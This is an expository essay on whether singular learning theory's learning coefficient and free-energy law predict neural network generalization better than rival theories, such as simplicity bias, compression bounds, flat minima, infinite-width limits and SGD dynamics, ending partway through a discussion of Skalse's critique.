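# Does singular learning theory predict anything about neural network generalization that rival theories do not?

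## What singular learning theory says

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models where different parameter settings can give the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with students and collaborators since about 2000, using algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes on which polynomials equal zero. Neural networks are models of this kind, and some researchers in deep learning and AI safety hope the theory will explain why they generalize. Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI Safety* that a large network can fit its training examples perfectly even when their labels are random, so a good fit alone cannot explain why trained networks do well on new data. Critics reply that SLT either repeats what other theories explain or holds only for an idealized Bayesian learner with a very large dataset.

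A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The loss measures how badly its outputs match the data. Training loss is the average over the examples used for training, and test loss is the average over fresh examples from the same source. Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on small random batches of examples and ends at a single parameter setting.

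A Bayesian learner assigns a weight to every parameter setting instead of choosing one. The weights it starts with, before any data arrive, are the prior. In SLT the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so after n examples the learner multiplies each prior weight by exp(−n × training loss). These weights, rescaled to sum to one, form the posterior. The learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Watanabe's theorems describe this learner, although nobody can carry out its calculations exactly for a large network.

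### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which any change to the parameters, even an infinitesimal one, changes the model's predictions. The loss of such a model is shaped like a bowl around the best parameters, and as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a bell curve that narrows around the bottom of the bowl. A model is singular if some change to its parameters, finite or infinitesimal, leaves its predictions the same.

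Neural networks easily break the conditions for a regular model. The common ReLU activation passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If you double the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halve its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, it contributes nothing to the output, so its incoming weights can take any values. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that ordinary feedforward ReLU networks are singular at every nontrivial weight setting.

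The scaling symmetry does little to distinguish one solution from another, because it exists wherever the neuron is in use. A switched-off neuron is more informative because it exists only in some parts of parameter space. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet calls the first kind of example boring and says the second is what makes the theory interesting. Different solutions have different amounts of this freedom, called degeneracy, and a Bayesian learner responds to the difference.

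### The learning coefficient

SLT measures degeneracy by volume. Write K(w) for the excess loss of a parameter setting w, meaning its true average loss minus the lowest the model can reach. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of all settings with excess loss below ε. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The whole number m is the multiplicity, and it supplies a logarithmic correction. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so near-optimal settings are plentiful.

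Small cases can be worked out by hand. For one parameter with K = w², the settings with K ≤ ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With K = w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, even though the best setting is still a single point. For K = (ab)² on a square, the area where K ≤ ε scales as √ε × log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The last loss is the squared error of a network with one ReLU neuron, which has an input weight a and an output weight b. Its inputs are spread evenly around zero, and its target output is always zero. The error is proportional to (ab)², so it is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form two lines that cross at a singularity, in the geometric sense of the word. At the crossing, either weight can change alone without raising the error, but changing both raises it.

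The table compares these losses with an ordinary bowl-shaped loss in two parameters. Each parameter runs from −1 to 1 under a flat prior, and the last two columns give the share of the parameter range where the loss is within the tolerance.

| Excess loss | Half the parameter count | λ | m | Share within 0.0001 | Share within 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
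| w⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| (ab)² | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.8% |

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2 and m is 1. In a singular model that can represent the truth exactly, λ is at most d/2 and often far less, provided the prior gives weight to the singular points. Watanabe (2022) notes in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to be objective, is zero at singularities, which makes λ at least d/2.

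In the simplest singular cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the parameters changes the function. Murfet's example in the podcast is a loss on ten variables that contains only eight of them, each squared, so λ = 8/2 = 4. A neural network's loss does not generally reduce to a sum of squares, and 2λ need not be a whole number, but Murfet and colleagues argue that 2λ is still the right count of effective parameters.

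They also stress that λ depends on the data source as well as the architecture. In their experiments with small networks, λ rose as the true function became more complex relative to the model. Critics of the theory dispute whether a small λ corresponds to simplicity in any sense defined independently of the theory.

The volume law also holds near a single solution. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Edmund Lau and colleagues restrict the volume to a neighborhood of one local minimum and call the resulting exponent the local learning coefficient (LLC). Two solutions in the same network can then have different values of λ. The curvature of the loss affects the volume only through the constant c, which matters less than the exponent when ε is small.

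Mathematicians know exact values of λ for only a few kinds of networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that these include deep linear networks, which have no activation function between layers, and derives upper bounds for three-layer networks with smooth activations. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters around the trained solution.

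### Free energy and the generalization law

The volume law controls the posterior. After n examples, the posterior multiplies the weight of a setting with excess loss K by roughly exp(−nK), so settings with K below about 1/n lose little weight. Their volume, V(1/n), is about n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is about λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

Watanabe's main theorem makes the argument exact. The free energy F of a model, or of a region of its parameter space, is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before rescaling. For large n,

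F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a constant

where L is the loss of the best setting on the data and the "constant" is a random quantity that stays bounded as n grows. Lower free energy means a more probable region. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second charges for complexity.

For a regular model, the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing statistical models, with a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n. Murfet and colleagues point out that anyone using the BIC would almost always reject a deep network because d is enormous. The approximation behind the BIC fails for singular models, for which the correct penalty is λ log n.

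The prediction about test loss follows almost at once. The free energy equals the total loss that a Bayesian learner runs up when it predicts the examples one after another, so the expected loss on the next example is the amount by which F grows when n increases by one. Since log(n+1) − log n is about 1/n,

expected test loss ≈ L + λ/n

with L now the lowest true loss the model can reach. Suppose a model has a million parameters and ten million examples. If it were regular, its expected excess loss would be 500,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.05. With λ = 10,000 it would be 0.001.

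This law describes only the difference between the learner's test loss and the lowest test loss the model could achieve. The gap between training loss and test loss is instead 2ν/n, where ν is what Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation, a measure of how much the probabilities given to individual examples vary across the posterior. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2. They can differ in singular models, so a small λ does not by itself imply a small gap between training and test loss.

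The λ/n law also applies to the average over the posterior, not to a single parameter setting. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives the excess loss of a single setting drawn at random from the posterior as (λ + ν)/n. For the setting that fits the data best, the excess loss is C/n, and Murfet and colleagues report that C is generally larger than λ in singular models. A trained network is a single setting, so even if it behaved like a draw from the posterior, its excess loss would not be λ/n.

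### What the theorems assume

Watanabe's proofs assume that the parameters lie in a closed, bounded region and that the samples are independent draws from one fixed source. They also assume that the loss is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The loss of a ReLU network may not be analytic, because ReLU has a kink at zero. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that the loss of one ReLU model is analytic at many of the solutions they studied but not all.

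The formulas describe the limit in which the model stays fixed and the sample size n grows without bound. They don't give the n at which the leading terms start to dominate, and a network with billions of parameters may never be trained on that much data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and works toward a version with guarantees at finite n.

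The remaining condition, which is the easiest to overlook, relates the model to the truth. The theorems hold if the model is regular or if the truth is realizable, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. A neural network trained on real data satisfies neither condition. For such cases Watanabe also requires relatively finite variance, which means that when two parameter settings are compared example by example, the variance of the difference must shrink at least as fast as its average.

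Watanabe's 2010 paper gives a small example where this fails. The data come from a round two-dimensional bell curve centered on the origin. The model is also a round bell curve, but its center must lie on a curve that nearly follows the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Centers near the best one are then almost equally wrong, but each in a different direction. Sampling noise shifts the learned center along the curve with little to counteract it, and its effect on the expected loss shrinks as n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. The condition has to be checked case by case for real networks on real data, and proving it for a large network looks out of reach.

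### Two competing solutions

The free energy formula applies to separate regions of one parameter space, so it can rank different solutions within the same network. Suppose region A contains a solution with λ = 20, and region B contains one with λ = 10 but a loss 0.002 higher. Ignoring smaller terms, B's worse fit raises its free energy by 0.002n relative to A's, and its lower complexity lowers it by 10 log n.

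At 10,000 examples, B's higher loss raises its free energy by 20 relative to A's, and its lower learning coefficient reduces it by 92. B's free energy is therefore lower by 72, which makes B more probable than A by a factor of about 10^31. The loss difference grows in proportion to n and the reduction only with its logarithm, so A becomes more probable above about 54,500 examples.

The odds switch quickly, from almost 100 to 1 in favor of B at 52,000 examples to about 90 to 1 in favor of A at 57,000. In SLT, such a jump is called a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as freezing. This jump happens as the number of examples grows. SGD normally trains on a fixed dataset, so a jump during training is a different event, which may or may not have the same cause.

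The omitted constants can change when the switch happens. If they favored B by 5, the switch would come about 2,700 examples later. The constants may be much larger in a large network, so the formula's prediction of when a transition happens could be far off even though the formula is correct in the limit.

Watanabe (2024) also warns, in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, that the region with the most posterior weight does not always predict best. In the example, if the learner were confined to one region, the λ/n law would give an excess loss of 20/n for A and 0.002 + 10/n for B, so A predicts better beyond 5,000 examples. Between 5,000 and 54,500 examples, the Bayesian learner therefore puts nearly all its weight on the solution with the higher test loss. At 20,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.001 for A and 0.0025 for B.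 When both solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ has both more posterior weight and lower test loss.

Chen and colleagues tested an actual pair of solutions. Their network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions, and its solutions arrange the features as the corners of regular polygons. The pentagon leaves one feature out and has λ = 7. The hexagon represents all six and has a lower loss, but it constrains three more parameters, which raises λ by 3/2, to 8.5. The free energy formula placed the switch from pentagon to hexagon near 600 examples, and sampling the posterior showed it between 600 and 700. The test was possible because λ can be derived exactly for the polygons that appear most often in this network. The researchers acknowledge the tension in applying a large-n formula to so few examples, and they do not trust the comparison below about 400.

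### From Watanabe's books to AI safety

Watanabe set out the theory in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and published a second book in 2018. Deep learning researchers made little use of the theory until Murfet and colleagues wrote their 2020 paper to invite them to work on it. It reached AI safety readers largely through Jesse Hoogland's post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, written in a training program for researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Hoogland was enthusiastic, but named the link between Bayesian inference and SGD as the biggest source of doubt.

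The 2023 papers on the local learning coefficient (LLC) and on the polygon network then gave researchers a quantity to measure in networks trained the ordinary way. As *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes it, this work treats the neighborhood of whatever parameters training has reached as a small Bayesian model. *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC to study which algorithm a network learns when several fit the data equally well. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research for AI safety, covered the LLC as a measure of a trained network's effective complexity.

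## What the rival theories predict, and what makes a prediction distinctive

Researchers can now estimate the learning coefficient of ordinary trained networks, but a result that agrees with SLT supports it over a rival theory only if the rival predicts something different. Several theories predict that neural networks are biased toward simple functions, and more than one predicts that training passes through stages, so finding either in a network doesn't distinguish between the theories that predict it.

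A prediction of SLT is distinctive if at least one serious rival contradicts it or does not imply it. When such a prediction comes true, it is evidence for SLT over that rival, provided nobody used the result to build or tune the SLT account.

### Prediction and accommodation

The proviso comes from an old dispute in the philosophy of science. A theory accommodates a result if its author used the result to construct the theory, and predicts the result otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that William Whewell thought a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

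John Worrall's account depends on use-novelty, which a result has if the theorist didn't need it to complete the theory. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. An experimenter can shine sodium light through two slits and calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark bands. Those bands then fit the completed theory, but they don't support the idea that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right bands for a single slit, that result does support the idea. It doesn't matter when a result was discovered. Mayo (2018), in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification*, points out that the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for general relativity even though astronomers already knew about it.

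Estimates of λ also depend on settings the researcher must choose, such as how far from the trained solution to sample. If a researcher adjusts these until the estimate jumps at a point where they already know the network changes, the jump is an accommodation rather than a prediction.

That need not make it worthless. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the method does not guard against overfitting (fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern). On their view, a researcher could tune the estimate on some networks and test it on others.

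The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), counts data as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed it if it were false. A claim about a class's average exam score passes such a test even though the teacher calculated it from the same scores, because it could hardly fit them if it were false. At the other extreme, a study compared many kinds of infant training with many later traits and reported the correlations that stood out, though some would have stood out by chance. Researchers who compute twenty complexity measures for each network and report the one that tracks test loss also risk reporting a chance correlation.

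SLT predicted the polygon network's switch from pentagon to hexagon using values of λ that nobody had fitted to the sampled posterior. This prediction is distinctive against the BIC, which gives both solutions the same penalty because they belong to the same network, and so would favor the better-fitting hexagon at every sample size. But a rival that counts the directions in which the loss curves upward, and uses half that count in place of λ, would predict the same switch, because half the count differs between the two polygons by exactly as much as λ does. The two methods give different results only for losses such as w⁴, whose curvature at the minimum is zero although λ is not.

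Deep learning theorists have lately set themselves a similar standard. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a "learning mechanics" resembling the branches of physics is emerging. They say it should make quantitative statements that simple, repeatable experiments can refute, and they prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to guarantees about the worst case. They discuss SLT separately, among other perspectives on deep learning. They see it as pursuing the same goal with different tools, and they don't judge whether it has met the standard. They acknowledge that the rest of the field has not fully met it. For instance, test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, but they know of no framework that can reliably predict the exponent in advance.

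### Functions that random parameters favor

SLT's closest rival starts from the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns to each parameter setting the function that the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, draw the parameters at random and ask how often each function comes up. The governing quantity is this probability, P(f). It obeys the bound

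P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+O(1))

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The term O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on f. Without the constant, a function whose shortest program has 100 bits could have a probability of at most about 10^(−30).

The bound follows from a coding argument. Given a description of the network and of the random draw, one can in principle calculate P(f) for every function and assign the shortest code words to the most probable functions. A function with probability P(f) gets a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The code word and the description together make a program for f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant, and rearranging gives the bound. The constant includes the length of the description, so the bound is informative only if the network is simple to describe compared with the functions.

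Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so researchers use the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b). Here K̃ is a computable substitute for K, often the compressed length of the function's table of outputs, and a and b depend on the network.

A network that produced every function equally often would satisfy the bound, because the bound rules out common complex functions but allows rare simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove a bias exists, and they looked for one by experiment. Their main network had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which allows 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never repeat one. But some functions came up repeatedly, and all the common ones were simple. The researchers estimated from the shape of the distribution that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude.

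On this account, extra width should matter little once the network can express all the functions. The optimizer should also matter little, since the theory assumes that SGD picks almost evenly among the parameter settings that fit the training data. Depth can matter. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, more ReLU layers strengthen a bias toward functions that give nearly the same answer everywhere.

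These experiments left open whether the bias causes good generalization or merely accompanies it, because the bias of a ReLU network barely changes with the scale of its weights. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the bias by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function. When the random initial weights of a deep tanh network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias toward simple functions weakens. The researchers trained such networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with large initial weights did much worse than the others on simple targets, and all the networks did badly on very complex ones.

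The effect is large because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has probability near 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If each function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at K = 100 would together be 32 times as likely as those at K = 50.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions learned by networks trained with a variant of SGD, for several targets and training set sizes. The full calculation was too big to do for image data, so there they could confirm only that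 larger initial weights went with worse generalization.

This effect is a distinctive prediction of the rival theory, because SLT cannot derive it from its leading terms. Widening a bell-curve prior still leaves positive weight on every singular point, so λ stays the same. The change affects only the bounded term of the free energy, which the formula does not specify.

The two accounts are otherwise similar, since both favor solutions that occupy a large volume of parameter space. SLT adds a claim about how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance, ε, tightens. Suppose one solution has volume ε and another has volume 1,000ε². The second has the larger λ, but it takes up more space until ε falls below 0.001, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 examples. An experiment could distinguish the theories in a case like this, where total volume and λ rank the solutions differently.

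If volume alone determined generalization, a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data would generalize as well as one trained with SGD. Two earlier teams had reached opposite conclusions about this, one using at most 32 training examples and the other using many more. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested it in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many of the networks that fit the training data perfectly reach each level of test accuracy.

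With 30 training images, the typical network that fit the training data classified 28% to 33% of test images correctly, while networks trained by gradient descent classified 46% to 61% correctly. With 600 images, the typical fitting network reached 66% to 77% and gradient training reached 71% to 89%. The advantage of gradient training shrank from 17–30 percentage points to 5–14, though not at every step for every network. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The networks were small, and 600 images are too few to show whether the remaining gap would close.

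The account has also changed since 2018. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that stochastic optimizers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation fails in a way that leads to feature learning, where the network's internal representations adapt to the task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, strengthened the preference for simple functions in a simplified network. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) likewise finds that keeping weights small acts as a strong prior favoring short programs.

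Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to simplicity in an objective sense. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects that any predictor we can run must use a computable measure of description length, and there are many such measures. Joar Skalse, who helped develop the parameter-function account, has used that account to criticize SLT's claims about simplicity.

### Compression bounds

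Another group of theories guarantees that a network which fits its training data, and which has a short description, will also do well on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such guarantees, some of them decades old, already account for the behavior that made deep learning look strange. In the simplest one, each possible function h gets a weight P(h) before the data arrive. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

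test error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

If shorter descriptions get more weight, log(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed network. If a network trained on a million examples compresses to 5 kilobytes, or 40,000 bits, its test error can exceed its training error by at most about 12 percentage points. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one function to a distribution over many.

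Wilson recommends a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise perfectly, but it still fits simple data with a simple curve if the penalty on each coefficient grows with the degree of its term. So the ability to memorize random labels, which helped start the puzzle about neural networks, is not unique to neural networks.

The bounds can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites one that puts the test error of an image classifier with millions of parameters at 16.6% or less, with 95% confidence. Wider networks can get tighter bounds because larger models often compress to smaller files after training. The optimizer and the initial weights affect a bound only by changing which solution training reaches.

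Wilson goes further and argues that good generalization doesn't need any special bias from SGD, citing in part an experiment in which randomly guessed networks performed competitively with trained ones. Pakman and colleagues note a later finding that initialization and the scaling of the loss could explain that result. The gaps they report themselves also count against Wilson's claim when data are scarce.

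It's hard to find a result that this framework rules out. The inequality holds for any optimizer and any prior chosen in advance, and a network that does far better than the bound doesn't contradict it. The framework also doesn't predict which network training will find, since the compressed size comes from the finished network.

One PAC-Bayes bound depends on the probability that random parameters fit all n training examples, and minus the logarithm of that probability is a free energy. If the probability falls as n^(−λ), the error is at most about (λ + 1)(log n)/n. SLT makes a more precise claim about a closely related quantity, the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner, which Watanabe's law puts at λ/n. An experiment that confirmed this exact rate without fitting λ to the test loss would favor SLT over a theory that gives only the upper bound.

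### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Wilson prefers a sum over all the eigenvalues h, called the effective dimensionality:

Σ h/(h + α)

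Each direction that curves much more than the chosen constant α counts as nearly one, and each flat direction counts as nearly zero. With α = 1, three directions with curvatures of 100, 100 and 0.01 have a total count of about 2.

According to the theory, flatter solutions generalize better, partly because their parameters need less precision, so the network can be compressed further. Wider networks should generalize well because flat solutions take up a larger share of parameter space as width increases. Larger steps and smaller batches should also help, since both push training toward flatter regions. The theory makes no comparably definite prediction about the effect of the amount of data or the initial weights.

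Gradient descent with step size η on the loss hx²/2, where h is the sharpness, multiplies x by 1 − ηh at each step. If h is greater than 2/η, x overshoots the minimum by more each time. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the sharpness of real networks rises during training and then hovers near 2/η. This value is 200 when η = 0.01, and doubling the step size halves it. They credit theorists with explaining why training settles there instead of diverging. Watanabe's formulas contain no step size, so they cannot yield this law.

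The law concerns curvature, though, and the link from curvature to test loss is weaker. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment that used misleading data to push a network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%, and the error closely tracked a measure of flatness. But ReLU neurons have a scaling symmetry, so rescaling the weights can change the curvatures without changing the function. Wilson concedes that flat solutions that generalize no better than sharp ones are easy to construct. The learning coefficient doesn't change under this rescaling, which gives SLT an advantage over raw curvature in such constructed cases, but not over flatness measures that account for the rescaling.

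### Networks of infinite width

We can study a neural network by treating it as infinitely wide, much as physicists often treat large systems as infinite. The result depends on how we scale the network's output with its width N. If the neurons have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √N, so dividing by √N keeps the output from growing with N. Once training lines the contributions up, tiny changes in each neuron add up to a large change in the output. As N grows, the neurons therefore barely move, and the features stay as they were at the start.

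Training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, a rule that assigns a similarity to every pair of inputs. The network predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar training inputs. Generalization depends on how the target function divides among the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs. The network needs less data to learn patterns with larger eigenvalues. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately calculate the test error of such networks.

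The kernel theory fails when feature learning matters. For targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than kernel methods do.

Mean-field theory describes networks that do learn features. If the output is divided by the number of neurons, N, instead of √N, each neuron has to move noticeably to change the output, and the theory describes how the distribution of neurons changes. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. Its weights grew and gathered around the three neurons' directions when the output scale was small, but hardly moved when it was large, even though the loss still fell. Mean-field theory has also yielded an account of delayed generalization on modular addition, a standard test case for SLT.

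This line of work produced the clearest successful prediction in deep learning theory. Engineers want to choose the learning rate (the step size in training) on a small network and reuse it on a large one. This fails with the usual scaling, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Analysis of infinitely wide networks led to a different scaling, called maximal update parameterization (μP), which lets features keep changing during training at any width. It predicts that the best learning rate should settle to a constant as width grows. The best rate stayed nearly constant across transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text.

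Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to their paper, says most of the field's results explain facts that researchers already knew, with this method as the main exception. The reviewer adds that simple toy models can also yield the scaling rule, and that engineers who train language models had not found such theories useful. Still, the prediction included a number that experiments could have proved wrong. It is an example of a successful prediction, but it doesn't favor either side on generalization because it concerns how to tune training rather than test loss.

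### Learning in stages

The remaining rival theory attributes good generalization to the path that training takes. On some problems, the path alone determines which of many solutions training reaches. For example, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually moves toward the boundary with the widest margin, although the loss has no explicit term for margin width.

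The path can also produce stages. Take a network with one input x that multiplies it by two weights, a and b, and has to learn the target sx. Its loss is proportional to (s − ab)². If a and b start out equal, very small steps of gradient descent make the product u = ab grow as

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, u gets halfway to s at time log(s/u₀)/(2s), approximately. With u₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 2 gets halfway at time 1.9 and one of strength 1 at time 3.5. With u₀ = 0.000001, the times are 3.6 and 6.9, so smaller initial weights increase the time between the stages.

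Deep linear networks learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first when their inputs are uncorrelated and their starting weights line up with the task. Simon and colleagues report that greater depth, noisier batches and weight decay strengthen this tendency, and that ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones. This order might help generalization if the strong relationships are mostly signal and the weak ones mostly noise.

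This calculation doesn't use a posterior, yet the loss still stays level and then drops suddenly. Each new component also adds to the effective number of parameters, so both theories could account for an estimate of λ that rose at every drop. Stages alone are therefore not distinctive of SLT. A prediction from λ would be distinctive if it correctly gave the timing of a stage, or the next solution, when the strengths of the components implied a different answer.

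| Theory | What governs generalization | More data | Greater width | Optimizer | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLT | λ, and also ν for a single parameter setting | Excess loss falls as λ/n, and the favored solution can switch | No general rule, but λ can stay far below half the parameter count | No role in the theorems | The width of a bell-shaped prior doesn't change λ |
| Parameter-function map | Probability that random parameters give the function | Eliminates functions that don't fit | Little effect once the network can express the functions | Secondary | Little effect with ReLU; large weights weaken the bias with tanh |
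| Compression bounds | Compressed size of the trained network | Ceiling on the gap falls as 1/√n | Can lower the ceiling | Matters only through the solution reached | Matter only through the solution reached |
| Flat minima | Curvature of the loss at the solution | No definite rule | Flat solutions take up more of the space | Large steps and small batches favor flatter solutions | No definite rule |
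| Kernel limit | Eigenvalues of a fixed kernel and how well they suit the target | Brings weaker patterns within reach | Brings the network closer to the fixed kernel | Small steps lead to kernel regression | Determine the kernel |
| Mean-field limit | Distribution of the neurons, which changes in training | Can need less than a kernel if few input directions matter | Leads to a limit in which features still change | Learning rate must scale correctly with width | A smaller output scale gives more feature learning |
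| SGD dynamics | Order in which training picks up components | Effect depends on the strength of each component | No single rule | Noisier batches strengthen the ordering | Smaller weights separate the stages |

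## Checking whether the theory says which functions are simple

SLT can explain why networks do well on ordinary tasks only if the solutions with a small λ are the ones that suit those tasks. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory contains no such link and therefore cannot explain generalization from limited data. Several SLT researchers conceded much of his argument in replies under the post.

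### Skalse's argument

Skalse begins by comparing a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, with a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The polynomial should do badly on new points, yet the network does well on new images. One commenter noted that polynomial fits can also improve as the degree rises past the point where they fit the data exactly, which makes the contrast less sharp than Skalse suggests, though the network's success still needs explaining.

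Skalse uses a simple test to rule out the possibility that the network has so many redundant parameters that it can't express the bad functions. The test is to train the network on the training images with their correct labels and the test images with random labels. The network can often fit all of them, so it can express functions that are right on every training image and wrong on most test images. Ordinary training rarely finds those functions, so the network must have an inductive bias, a tendency to choose some of the functions that fit the training data over others.

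The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. To understand how a learner generalizes, we have to understand its inductive bias.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner depends on its prior over the parameters and on its parameter-function map.
3. SLT abstracts away from both.
4. So SLT cannot explain how the learner generalizes.

Skalse adds that classical theory already explains why learners succeed with unlimited data, which leaves limited data as the real puzzle.

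Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the third step. λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map together, so a different map can give a different λ. Foré is right about λ, but Skalse has a point about the theorems, which hold for a very wide class of maps and don't identify which functions have a small λ under a neural network's map. The third step is also nearly right about the prior, because changing the prior's width doesn't change λ. It follows that SLT cannot explain generalization in networks until somebody works out λ for the functions they might learn, which is a weaker conclusion than Skalse's.

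Skalse also calls the λ/n law a "Bayesian sleight of hand", arguing that it guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's own implicit prior. This isn't quite right, because Watanabe proved the law for each true distribution separately. The learner's bias affects λ, which is larger for some true distributions than for others. But Skalse wanted to know whether the true distributions we meet in practice are the ones with a small λ, and we can't infer that from the law.

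### The polynomial example

To show that a small λ need not mean a simple function, Skalse describes a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

In Skalse's example, a learner sees one data point, y = 1 at x = 1. The constant function 1 fits it, and so do x² and x⁴. The constant is intuitively the best guess, but Skalse claims that x⁴ has the smallest λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. If so, the learner would be biased toward complex functions. Murfet replied that many parameter settings compute each function, and left open which function has the smallest λ.

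The calculation doesn't support Skalse's claim. It uses the population loss, which is the average loss over fresh examples, and assumes normally distributed noise. If the inputs take at least five different values, the excess loss near a solution behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their values of λ add.

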